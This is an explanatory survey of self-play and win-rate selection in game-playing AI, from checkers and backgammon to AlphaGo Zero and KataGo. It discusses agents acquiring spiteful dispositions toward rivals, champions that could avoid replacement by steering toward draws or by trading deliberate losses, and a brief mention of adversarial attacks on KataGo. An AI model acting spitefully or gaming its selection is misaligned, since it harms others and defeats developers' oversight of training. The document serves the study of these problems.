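# Training AI agents to win: self-play, leagues and selection by win rate

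## What it means to select agents by winning

Selection by winning means training artificial agents, and choosing which of them to keep, by how often they beat opponents. An agent here is any program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as a chess engine. Developers used the practice for early checkers and backgammon programs, then for Go, poker and the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and recently for language models, the programs behind chatbots. A win rate depends on the opponents an agent faced, unlike more familiar scores such as the accuracy of a program that labels photographs, which doesn't depend on what other programs do.

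Selecting agents by winning has produced play beyond human expertise in several games. It has also raised the worry that agents selected for beating others might acquire a lasting tendency to harm them. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore suggest that developers whose candidate models interact with one another should select them on absolute rather than relative performance. How far the worry is justified depends a good deal on what developers reward, which agents they keep, and which games they use.

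### Reward and selection

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for the policy that collects the most reward on average over time, often counting later rewards somewhat less.

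The policy gradient is a common way to turn reward into better play. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train language models on two-player games. The game engine gives a player +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. The training algorithm subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected result for that game and seat. It then adjusts the parameters to make the player's actions more likely if the remainder is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the player who moves first averages +0.2, a win from that seat counts as 0.8 and a loss as -1.2, so an expected win changes the parameters less than an upset does. The update can reinforce a winner's blunders along with its good moves, and it takes many games for the good moves to be reinforced more than the blunders.

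This arithmetic doesn't require the agent to want reward. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward shapes a network's computations, but that this doesn't make reward what the agent values.

In selection, a developer compares several agents, or several versions of one agent, then keeps some, discards others and perhaps copies the best. This changes which agents exist without changing the parameters of any of them, much as a breeder changes a population of dogs by choosing which ones mate, without training them.

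*A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) describes a training loop that uses both mechanisms. The loop maintains a pool of policies called the menagerie. Before each game, a sampling rule draws opponents from the pool. The players collect rewards during the game, and the learning algorithm updates the policy in training. A separate gating function then determines whether the new version joins the pool and which older versions leave it. Hernandez and colleagues compare the gate to the "hall of fame" in evolutionary algorithms, which are programs that imitate natural selection by varying and culling candidate solutions.

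Win rate can shape an agent through the reward used to update it or through the test used to decide which versions to keep. Suppose a chess program gets +1 for every win, and its developer carries each new version forward regardless of its results. Winning then affects the program only through reward. Now suppose the program gets reward for capturing pieces, and the developer keeps a new version only if it beats the previous one in more than half their games. Winning is no longer rewarded, but it determines which versions survive. If the versions also differ in how heavily they weigh a captured piece against a lost one, the test will favour weightings that win, even though no reward ever acted on the weighting itself. Many systems use both routes, so an account of what training rewarded may leave out part of what shaped the agent.

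### Self-play and relative performance

Most of these systems train through self-play, in which an agent plays against its current self or earlier copies of itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) compares this to "a dragon biting its own tail". It explains that the opponent is the environment for an agent learning a board game, so when the opponent is the same agent, the system learns from itself.

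In the simplest version, which Hernandez and colleagues call naive self-play, every player uses the latest policy, so each update changes both sides at once. Other versions have some players use frozen earlier copies. The two sides can also take turns learning. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training one agent while the other's policy stays fixed, then swapping their roles.

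Games differ in how the players' payoffs relate. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs always add up to the same constant, conventionally zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. Go and chess are zero-sum if only the result counts. In a general-sum game, the total can vary, and players can gain or lose together. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version given in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), each player gets two years in jail if both lie to the police and seven if both confess. If only one confesses, the confessor gets one year and the other gets eight. The total is four, fourteen or nine years, so the players' choices affect the total jail time as well as how it is divided.

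Absolute performance is how well an agent does on a measure that does not depend on others' results, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves. Relative performance is how well it does compared with others, for example its win rate or rank. A rating, such as a chess player's Elo number, summarizes results against many opponents as one number for skill.

Li and colleagues point out that when an agent plays itself in a zero-sum game, the return averaged over both seats is always zero, however well the agent plays. The average training score therefore cannot show whether the agent is improving, so a developer has to test it against an older version or an outside opponent, or in some other way.

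Ideally, developers would measure an agent's strength against every possible opponent. Hernandez and colleagues treat this as the solution to aim for, but note that computing it is infeasible in all but toy cases. Developers instead use a small set of opponents, and the agent may simply learn the habits of those opponents.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the choice of opponents can matter. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Against someone who always plays rock, it is paper. The game is also non-transitive, because scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, but scissors lose to rock. In a pool where 60 per cent of the agents always play rock, 20 per cent paper and 20 per cent scissors, the best response is paper.

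| Agent | Wins against | Loses to | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 20% of the pool | 20% | 0 |
| Paper | 60% | 20% | +40 points |
| Scissors | 20% | 60% | -40 points |

In a rock-paper-scissors pool where most agents play rock, a developer who keeps the agents with the best records will keep those that play paper. Once paper fills the pool, scissors has the best record, and then rock does again. Selection keeps picking winners, but the agents don't get any better at the game. An agent that chooses among the three at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but it never has the best record in a pool like this one.

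This can happen in practice too. Hernandez and colleagues trained agents with several forms of self-play in a simple environment and found policies that moved in cycles. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes the same weakness of plain self-play, in which agents may forget how to beat earlier versions of themselves. A high win rate is evidence of strength against the agents in the pool, and how well it predicts strength against other agents depends on which ones the pool included.

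### Why developers measure by winning

Developers put up with this because relative measures are convenient. Li and colleagues give three reasons for training language models on two-player zero-sum games. The game engine computes the result, so no human has to grade anything. Play generates the data, so the supply is unlimited. And because the same model plays both sides, the opponent improves along with the learner.

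Self-play's most valuable feature may be that it tends to match opponents in skill without anyone arranging it, which is why *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes it as producing a natural curriculum. A beginner who plays only a grandmaster loses every game and gets little indication of which moves were less bad, and a strong player learns just as little from beating beginners.

An absolute score may also be hard to define. Someone has to decide what a bishop is worth, or how good a half-built base in a strategy game is, and an agent trained on a poor estimate will learn to score well on that estimate. Hernandez and colleagues mention new games for which no expert knowledge exists and a handwritten evaluation does not help, though the rules of such a game still determine who won.

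In a contest, winning is the task, so a Go program that builds elegant positions but loses has failed at what its developers wanted. The case for a relative measure such as win rate is weaker when the activity has value apart from the contest, as when two systems negotiate a deal that could benefit both.

### When a lead costs something

A small example shows where the two kinds of measure differ. An agent must choose between two actions, each of which gives points to the agent and to one rival.

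| Action | Agent's points | Rival's points | Agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Option A gives the agent and its rival 3 points each, while option B gives the agent 2 and its rival none. A is better if the agent is judged by its own score. B is better if the agent is judged by its lead or by whether it wins, because A is a draw and B is a win by 2 points. Choosing B over A lowers the agent's score by one point and its rival's by three.

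Spite is accepting a loss in order to make another worse off. An agent that picks B because its rival ends up with nothing is spiteful. To measure how hostile an agent must be to pick B, suppose it values its own points plus $w$ times its rival's points, where $w$ is zero if it is indifferent to the rival, positive if benevolent and negative if hostile. Then A is worth $3 + 3w$ and B is worth 2, so the agent prefers B whenever $w$ is below $-1/3$. An agent that cares only about its lead has $w = -1$, well below that threshold.

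The words "in order to" in the definition matter because choosing B does not by itself establish the agent's motive. Suppose the developer rewards the agent only for finishing ahead. The agent then loses no reward by choosing B, since it gives up a point that never counted toward its reward and gains a win that did. The same choice looks spiteful when measured in the game's points but merely self-interested when measured in reward. Macé and colleagues define spite by motive alone, calling an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate others' preferences. Such an agent need not give up anything to cause the harm.

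A single choice is weak evidence of a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, whatever produces it inside the agent. Psychologists study something similar in people called "social value orientation", which Van Lange and colleagues (1997) defined as stable preferences for certain patterns of outcomes for oneself and others. Taking B once, in the game that trained the agent, shows much less than a stable preference. There would be stronger evidence of a disposition if the agent kept taking B in unfamiliar games where a lead earned it nothing.

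### What a zero-sum game cannot reveal

The difference between A and B disappears in a strictly zero-sum game with two players. If the agent's payoff there is $s$, its rival's is $-s$. An agent that gives its rival's payoff the weight $w$ therefore values the outcome at

$$s + w(-s) = (1 - w)s.$$

For every $w$ below 1, this quantity increases with $s$. The selfish agent with $w = 0$, the agent with $w = -1$ that wants the largest lead, and an extremely hostile agent with $w = -10$ therefore rank all possible moves in the same order. Even an agent with some goodwill towards its rival, say $w = 0.5$, plays to win, because it loses a full point for each point it hands over and values the rival's gain at only half a point. Only above $w = 1$ would an agent start to lose on purpose. Any move that helps the agent here hurts its rival equally, so no record of moves, however long, can show which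 of the two the agent aims at.

A Go program that crushes its opponent has not shown whether it is selfish, hostile or mildly kind, because equally skilled players with any of these motives would play the same way. Training on a zero-sum game therefore doesn't rule out hostility, since a hostile agent would earn the same rewards as a selfish one and pass the same selection test. This argument applies only to strictly zero-sum games between two players. It does not hold if there is a third player, because harming one rival may then benefit the other, or if both sides can gain or lose together.

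A game that is not zero-sum can separate the motives, but not every such game does. In the prisoner's dilemma, Hartman counted at least five motives that could lead a player to defect (confess, in the version above), including gaining as much as possible, gaining more than the other player, reducing the other's payoff and avoiding risk. The test has to be a choice in which these motives would lead to different actions.

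Liu, Stivers and colleagues (2024), in *Wherefore art thou competitors?*, studied such choices in people, using answers from 8,021 participants in 31 countries and regions, most of them students. One questionnaire offered three ways to divide points with a hypothetical other person, such as 480 each, 540 for oneself and 280 for the other, or 480 for oneself and 80 for the other. Choosing the third division over the second means giving up 60 points to widen a lead from 260 to 400, which is the same as choosing B over A but with different numbers. Of the participants whose answers were consistent enough to classify, 13.7 per cent were competitors, meaning that they preferred the largest lead.

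A second questionnaire, given to the same people, identified only 2.7 per cent as competitors. Four of its six items could not distinguish competitors from people who just wanted the most points, and in the items where the largest share for oneself also brought the largest lead, the two groups chose the same or nearly the same divisions. Liu and colleagues think the second questionnaire misses competitors for this reason. They also could not rule out that the first one finds too many, because every item includes an option to get ahead at the other person's expense, which may itself prompt people to compete.

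## Before 2017: checkers, backgammon and competing populations

Some early game-playing programs learned from wins through reward, some through selection, and some through both. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that used wins mainly for selection. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. It trained by playing a copy of itself. One version, Alpha, adjusted its weights after each move to bring its score for the current position closer to the score it got by looking ahead. The other, Beta, kept its weights fixed for the whole game.

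If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after about three of these the program set Alpha's heaviest weight to zero to force its learning in a different direction. The program used game results only for these two changes, not for the move-by-move adjustments.

Samuel reported that after 8 to 10 hours of machine play, his checkers program played better than he did. It later won a game against one of America's best players, but Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay masters.

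### TD-Gammon

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from IBM, learned from rewards for winning. In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their checkers around a board in opposite directions. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start. A win counts double if the loser has not taken any checkers off the board.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explains that a neural network looked at each position and estimated how the game would end. The same network chose the moves for both sides, always picking the move with the best estimate for the side to play. After each move, training changed the network's weights $w$ by

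$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k.$$

Here $Y_t$ is the estimate at move $t$, and $\alpha$ is a small number that sets the size of the change. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ measures how much each weight affected the estimate at move $k$. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the formula raises the earlier estimates too, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, so the result gradually affects the estimates for opening positions.

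The network started with random weights, and its first games could last several thousand moves. A version given only the position of the checkers, with no expert knowledge built in, reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. It was then about as good as Neurogammon, which Tesauro had earlier trained on records of expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features produced TD-Gammon 1.0, and later versions also searched ahead. According to the MIT course page *TD-Gammon*, the program trained on 1.5 million games against itself.

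| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Robertie, Magriel and Davis | 51 | -13 |
| 2.0 | Top players at the 1992 World Cup | 38 | -7 |
| 2.1 | Robertie | 40 | -1 |

Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, but other evidence also suggested that TD-Gammon was strong. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, judged version 2.1 to be within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best humans. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon, which had trained only on the results of games against itself, favoured moving one of the back checkers instead, and after that move had some success in tournaments, nearly all experts adopted it.

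### Selection without reward

Was the learning formula responsible, or would any method have worked with backgammon and self-play? Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this by removing the formula. They used a similar network with 3,980 weights, all starting at zero, and a procedure known as hill-climbing:

1. Copy the current champion and add a little random noise to its weights, which gives a challenger.
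2. Play the champion against the challenger for a number of games.
3. If the challenger wins more than half, make it the new champion. Otherwise keep the old one.

The networks improved quickly at first, then became mediocre. It can take hundreds of games to tell which of two similar players is better, so a lucky novice sometimes replaced a well-tested champion. Pollack and Blair therefore had the networks play games in pairs, with the same dice and the order of play reversed, so that identical networks would always win one each. After a successful challenge, they also moved the champion's weights only 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's, instead of replacing the champion outright.

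At first the challenger had to win three games out of four. The requirement rose to five out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. By generation 100,000 the champion won 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good public program, and the best networks from the project won about 45 per cent. Only one of ten repeat runs on the same timetable produced a competitive player. All ten runs produced one when Pollack and Blair instead raised the requirement each time the challengers' success rate exceeded 15 per cent.

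They concluded that TD-Gammon owed its success mainly to backgammon and self-play rather than to its learning formula. Tesauro disagreed in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*. He tested his 1992 networks directly against Pubeval, and they did substantially better than the hill-climber. He suggested that hill-climbing had learned only a linear approximation to good play, in which a feature such as holding a certain point has the same value regardless of the rest of the board. His result weakens the claim that the learning formula mattered little, but the hill-climber still shows that selection by winning can produce a fair backgammon player without any reward.

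### Why it worked in backgammon

Pollack and Blair tested how much the choice of opponent mattered by having the champion and challenger each play a third network instead of each other. Learning was fast at first with a weak third network, then slowed as wins became easy, and it started very slowly with a strong one. Both did worse than using the champion as the third network, because the champion kept the chance of winning near 50 per cent throughout.

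They also thought the game itself helped. The dice lead to positions that two similar networks would otherwise never reach, and a game of backgammon cannot end in a draw. An early bad move is rarely fatal, whereas in chess an early blunder can settle the game and make the remaining moves nearly useless for learning. When the generation-100,000 network played itself, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent while the two sides could still hit each other's checkers, so there was something to learn from the next move in almost every position.

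Self-play can go wrong because the champion only has to avoid being replaced, which it can do without playing well. Pollack and Blair described training as a second game played on top of the first, in which the challenger is a teacher looking for weaknesses and the champion is a student trying not to be corrected. A champion that steers every chess game towards a draw gives its challengers few chances to find a weakness. Two players could also take turns losing games they could have won, so that neither pulls ahead. The players don't have to intend any of this, because selection preserves any pair of habits that keeps the champion in place.

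Pollack and Blair called such outcomes "mediocre stable states". These states are Nash equilibria of the training game, so neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone. They thought that the dice make it hard to keep a backgammon game within a narrow range of positions, and that losing on purpose is difficult to arrange because an early mistake rarely decides the game.

### Populations that compete

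Other researchers let whole populations compete, an approach called competitive coevolution. Hillis, for example, evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. Cartlidge recounts in *Rules of Engagement* (2004) that ordinary evolution produced poor networks, so Hillis evolved a second population of test lists that scored well when the networks failed to sort them. The best network needed only one more comparison than the best known solution.

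Coevolution often failed, though, and Cartlidge attributes this to scoring individuals only against one another. Populations may settle into a mediocre stable state or cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. They may specialize so narrowly that a small change defeats them. They may also disengage, when one side becomes so strong that all its members win every contest. All members of a side then have the same score, so selection can't favor any of them over the others, and both populations drift.

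Rosin and Belew proposed several remedies in *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997) and tested them on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game of taking objects from piles. One remedy, the hall of fame, stores good individuals from past generations. The individuals being evaluated, called hosts, play a sample of these as well as their current opponents, called parasites, so losing the ability to beat old opponents counts against a host. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar later trained against a pool of past opponents too.

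The second remedy, competitive fitness sharing, gives more points for beating a parasite that few hosts can beat. A host earns $1/n$ points for beating a parasite, where $n$ is the number of hosts that beat it. Suppose nine of ten hosts beat the same five parasites, earning $5 \times 1/9 \approx 0.56$ points each. The tenth beats only one parasite, which no other host can beat, and earns a full point. Selecting hosts by their number of wins would keep the nine and discard the tenth, even though it is the only host that can beat that parasite.

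Cartlidge addressed disengagement with reduced virulence, a method that gives parasites less credit for beating every host than for beating only some of them. A parasite that beats every host doesn't show which hosts are better. The method kept populations engaged in both simple and complex problems, so in this case selecting opponents for winning as much as possible made training worse.

It is also hard to tell whether coevolution is working. If pursuers and evaders in a simulation improve at the same rate, the share of successful chases stays flat, as it would if neither improved. *Tracking the Red Queen*, a 1995 paper by Cliff and Miller on such simulations, proposed testing current individuals against their opponents' ancestors. Current individuals should beat older generations if progress is steady, but lose to some of them if the populations are cycling. Cartlidge later found that the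 resulting plots can be ambiguous and need to be combined with other checks.

Pollack and Blair had used a similar check, and their later networks generally did better against saved champions from generations 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They also used an absolute measure, the average number of rolls a network needed to clear its checkers from a fixed endgame position. Pubeval averaged 16.6 rolls, fewer than any of their networks.

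### Winning more while getting worse

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, studied these failures in games so simple that an observer always knows how good each player is. Each player is a number or a list of numbers, and higher numbers mean higher objective fitness. Selection acts only on subjective fitness, which is how well a player does against the opponents it meets.

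Noble describes the experiments in the lecture *Co-evolutionary Design II*. In the simplest game, each player is one number from 0 to 100, and the higher number wins. Two populations of 25 reached the maximum when each player met 15 opponents from the other population, but they repeatedly disengaged when each player met only one.

In the next games, each player had ten numbers. When the number on which two players differed most decided the contest, players specialized in a few numbers at a time, and none became good at all ten. When the number on which they were most similar decided it, objective fitness could fall. Noble notes that random drift did not cause the fall.

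A smaller version, in which each player has two numbers, shows how selection can do this. The players compare whichever number differs less between them, and the player with the higher value wins.

| Player | Numbers | Total | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 and 6 | 12 | R |
| Q | 7 and 1 | 8 | P |
| R | 0 and 2 | 2 | Q |

P and Q differ by 1 on the first number and by 5 on the second, so the first number decides and Q wins 7 to 6. R then beats Q on the second number, 2 to 1. A procedure that keeps whichever player beats the current champion can therefore go from P to Q to R, and the sum of the champion's two numbers falls from 12 to 8 to 2 even though each new champion beat the previous one.

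Q wins partly because its second number is low. A player with 7 and 6 would only draw with P, because their second numbers are equal and so decide the contest. Lowering the second number to 1 makes the first numbers decide instead, and Q's is higher. A player with 7 and 8 would also beat P, but selection by winning would not favor it over Q.

Average scores would not reveal the decline, because in a zero-sum contest they stay the same however well the players play. The only sign of it in the win record is that P, the original champion, beats R. Testing R against a hall of fame that includes P would reveal that loss.

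In most games, nobody can measure a player's objective fitness directly like this. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (2015) argues that real games may only allow approximations, such as results against a broad range of opponents. A developer who sees a rising win rate in checkers or StarCraft therefore has no exact fitness score to compare it with.

### Small populations and spite

Selection for winning produced bad players in these failures. According to biological theory, it can also, under some conditions, favour players whose actions harm both themselves and others. The economist Mark Schaffer worked out the basic result in two papers, *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies for a Finite Population and a Variable Contest Size* in 1988 and *Are Profit-Maximisers the Best Survivors?* in 1989.

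A strategy spreads if those who use it do better than the population average. In a very large population one individual hardly affects that average, so it can only get ahead by raising its own payoff. In a small one, it can also get ahead by pulling the average down. Let $\pi_i$ be the payoff of individual $i$ in a population of $N$, and let $\bar\pi$ be the average over everyone, including $i$. Then

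$$\pi_i - \bar\pi = \frac{N-1}{N}\left(\pi_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\pi_j\right).$$

The fraction in front is the same for every strategy, so selection favours the strategy with the largest bracketed term, which is an individual's own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. Each rival's payoff has a weight of $-1/(N-1)$, as if the individual were slightly hostile to every other member of the population.

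The choice between actions A and B from the previous section shows how quickly this weight shrinks. Action A gives an agent and its rival 3 points each, while B gives the agent 2 and the rival none. In this example, everyone else in the population gets 3 points either way.

| Population | Weight on each rival | Own payoff minus others' average, A | Own payoff minus others' average, B |
|---|---|---|---|
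| 2 | -1 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | -0.11 | 0 | -0.67 |
| 100 | -0.01 | 0 | -0.97 |

Selection favours the harmful action B in a population of two, neither action in a population of four, and A in populations of 10 or 100. In larger populations, most of the benefit from harming a rival goes to third parties, who also gain on the victim without giving anything up.

The harm is diluted this way only when it falls on a single rival. An action that takes one point from every other member lowers their average by a full point, whatever the population size. Schaffer's 1989 paper applied the idea to firms. A firm big enough to affect the market price can produce more than the profit-maximizing amount, which lowers the price for everyone. If its rivals lose more than it does, it may outlast firms that maximize profit.

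The "others" in the formula are the agents competing for places in the next generation, who may not be the opponents in the game. Pollack and Blair's champion and challenger competed for survival and also played each other, so they were a population of two, with the largest possible weight on harm. This weight made no difference because their game was zero-sum. When hosts and parasites form separate populations, a host competes for survival with other hosts, so taking points from a parasite doesn't by itself help the host survive.

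The formula also assumes that selection acts on points. If it acts on wins, agents have an incentive to choose B whether there are two of them or 100, because B turns a draw into a win. Winning already depends on how an agent's score compares with its rival's. When OpenAI later trained agents to play Dota 2, it built a similar comparison into the reward by subtracting the enemy team's average reward.

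## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: beating one's previous self, 2017 to 2018

The London company DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo Zero to play Go entirely through self-play. Like TD-Gammon, it learned from the results of its games, but a new version also had to beat the best earlier one before it could supply further training games. DeepMind left this selection step out of its next program, AlphaZero, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much the step mattered.

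In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 intersections. At the end, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. The player who moves second usually gets 7.5 extra points, which rules out draws.

An earlier version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Its training had begun with imitating human experts' moves. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wanted to do without such data because human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

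### The training loop

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network with two outputs. For a position $s$, it gives a vector $\mathbf{p}$ of probabilities for every move and a forecast $v$ of the result for the player to move, from -1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest probability. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in three repeated steps:

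1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until reaching a position that the search has not yet examined.
2. Have the network evaluate that position.
3. Use this forecast to update the average value of every move on the path.

The most promising move $a$ in a position $s$ is the one with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

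Here $Q$ is the average forecast from the continuations explored so far, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. The second term shrinks as the search tries a move more often, so the search also explores moves it has rarely tried. After 1,600 repetitions, which took about 0.4 seconds, the program chose its move using search probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, based on how often the search had tried each move. These usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities.

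Training then adjusted the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The result $z$ is +1 if the player to move went on to win and -1 otherwise. If the network predicted 0.2, a win adds 0.64 to the loss and a defeat adds 1.44. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search. The last term, scaled by a small constant $c'$, keeps the parameters from growing too large.

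AlphaGo Zero's network learned to copy the search's move probabilities for both players, regardless of who won, unlike a network trained by policy gradient. Game results shaped its play indirectly. They improved the network's forecasts of who would win, better forecasts improved the search, and the network then copied the improved search.

### The gate

Three processes ran in parallel during AlphaGo Zero's training. One kept training the network on positions from the most recent 500,000 games. Another took a copy of the network every 1,000 training steps and tested it over 400 games against the best version so far. If the copy won more than 55 per cent, it became the new best version. The third had the best version play itself, in batches of 25,000 games, to produce new training data.

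Silver and colleagues set the threshold above half to avoid selecting on noise alone, which had let lucky novices replace champions in Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiment. If each game were an independent coin toss, a copy exactly as strong as the best version would pass about 2 per cent of the time. The threshold also blocked many small improvements, since a copy with a true win rate of 52 per cent would pass only about one time in ten.

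Failing the gate had a much smaller effect on a network in AlphaGo Zero than in the backgammon experiment, because training continued from the latest parameters whether or not they had passed. The gate only determined which version generated the games.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version against only one opponent, the current best version. Suppose the current best wins 240 of 400 games against a player with an unusual style. A new version wins 240 of 400 against the current best but only 140 of 400 against the unusual player. The new version still passes, because the test doesn't include the unusual player. It then generates the training games, and if neither side ever plays in the unusual style, those games contain nothing that would correct the weakness. Games from earlier best versions stay in the training data for a while, but 20 new batches are enough to replace them all.

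Silver and colleagues report that learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillations or forgetting that earlier research had led them to expect. But smooth progress against known opponents doesn't rule out a weakness against an unknown one. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attacks that defeat KataGo, a later program with similar training.

### Results against earlier versions

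DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time from random play. In the shorter run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours. The longer run used a larger network and took 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version whose training had started from human games and which had beaten top professionals 60-0 online.

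| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

On this scale, a player with a 200-point lead is expected to win about 75 per cent of games. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human players. Silver and colleagues included the results of the matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion, Fan Hui, to connect the scale to human play. They explain that "self-play bias" would otherwise have made the ratings unrealistically high.

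DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted 54.3 per cent of moves in professional games correctly, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network from the three-day run. Yet the self-taught network was the stronger player within its first 24 hours of training. Selecting networks by how well they predicted expert moves, an absolute measure, would have kept the weaker player.

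### Dropping the gate

AlphaZero used nearly the same method for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Chess and shogi allow draws, which count as 0, so AlphaZero maximized its expected result rather than its chance of winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that DeepMind also removed the step of evaluating networks and selecting a best player. AlphaZero updated one network continually and always generated games with its latest parameters.

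AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. This shows that a program could reach that level without the gate, but the gate may still have helped AlphaGo Zero, since the two programs also differed in other ways.

| | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | AlphaZero, Go |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 21 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
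| Positions per step | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Search repetitions per move in training | 1,600 | 800 |
| Rotations and reflections of the board | Used | Not used |
| Gate | More than 55% of 400 games | None |

AlphaZero had over four times as many games to learn from, but AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. Either difference could have hidden any effect of the gate. Training the same program with and without the gate would be a clean test, but neither paper reports one.

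The fuller account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), describes a longer Go training run of 13 days, after which AlphaZero won 61 per cent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Separate training runs reached similar strength, so the success of continual updating was not due to one lucky run. AlphaZero also did well against programs that had played no part in its training. It won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, and won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion.

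The gate probably mattered little for strength, then, as long as the reward for winning remained. Even without the gate, AlphaZero kept some choices that had been selected by results. DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings for self-play performance, and Silver and colleagues reused most of that program's settings in AlphaZero.

### Winning by half a point

AlphaGo Zero got the same reward for winning by half a point as for winning by 50. This reward favours safe moves when the program is ahead, even if they give up points.

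| | Safe move | Ambitious move |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% | 95% |
| Margin if White wins | 2.5 points | 20.5 points |
| Expected result (+1 or -1) | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Expected margin | 2.4 points | 19.0 points |

A program that maximizes its expected result plays the safe move and gives up nearly 17 points on average, which may look slack to a human spectator. If every reasonable move is certain to win, they all have the same expected result however many points they keep, so the program may also play moves that lose points without making the win any safer.

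In May 2017, AlphaGo Master won its first game against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked human player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. A reward for winning by any margin would produce this kind of result, although the score alone can't show whether the program gave points away.

KataGo's reward also includes the score. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes a program that learns much as AlphaGo Zero did, but surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. For a final lead of $x$ points, KataGo's search maximizes the expected value of

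$$\operatorname{sign}(x) + c_{\text{score}}\,\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right).$$

The first part is +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. In the second, $b$ is the width of the board and $x_0$ is the lead the network predicts at the start of the search. Wu set $c_{\text{score}}$ to 0.5 at first and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training.

The arctangent levels off, so gains near the expected score count most, and a huge lead adds little more than a large one. With $c_{\text{score}}$ at 0.4, the second part always lies between -0.4 and 0.4, while the difference between winning and losing is 2. On a full-sized board, a guaranteed gain of 10 points over the expected lead adds about 0.12, as much as a 6-percentage-point increase in the chance of winning. If White expects a lead of 2.5 points in the example above, the safe move is worth about 0.98 and the ambitious one about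 1.08, so KataGo would choose the ambitious one.

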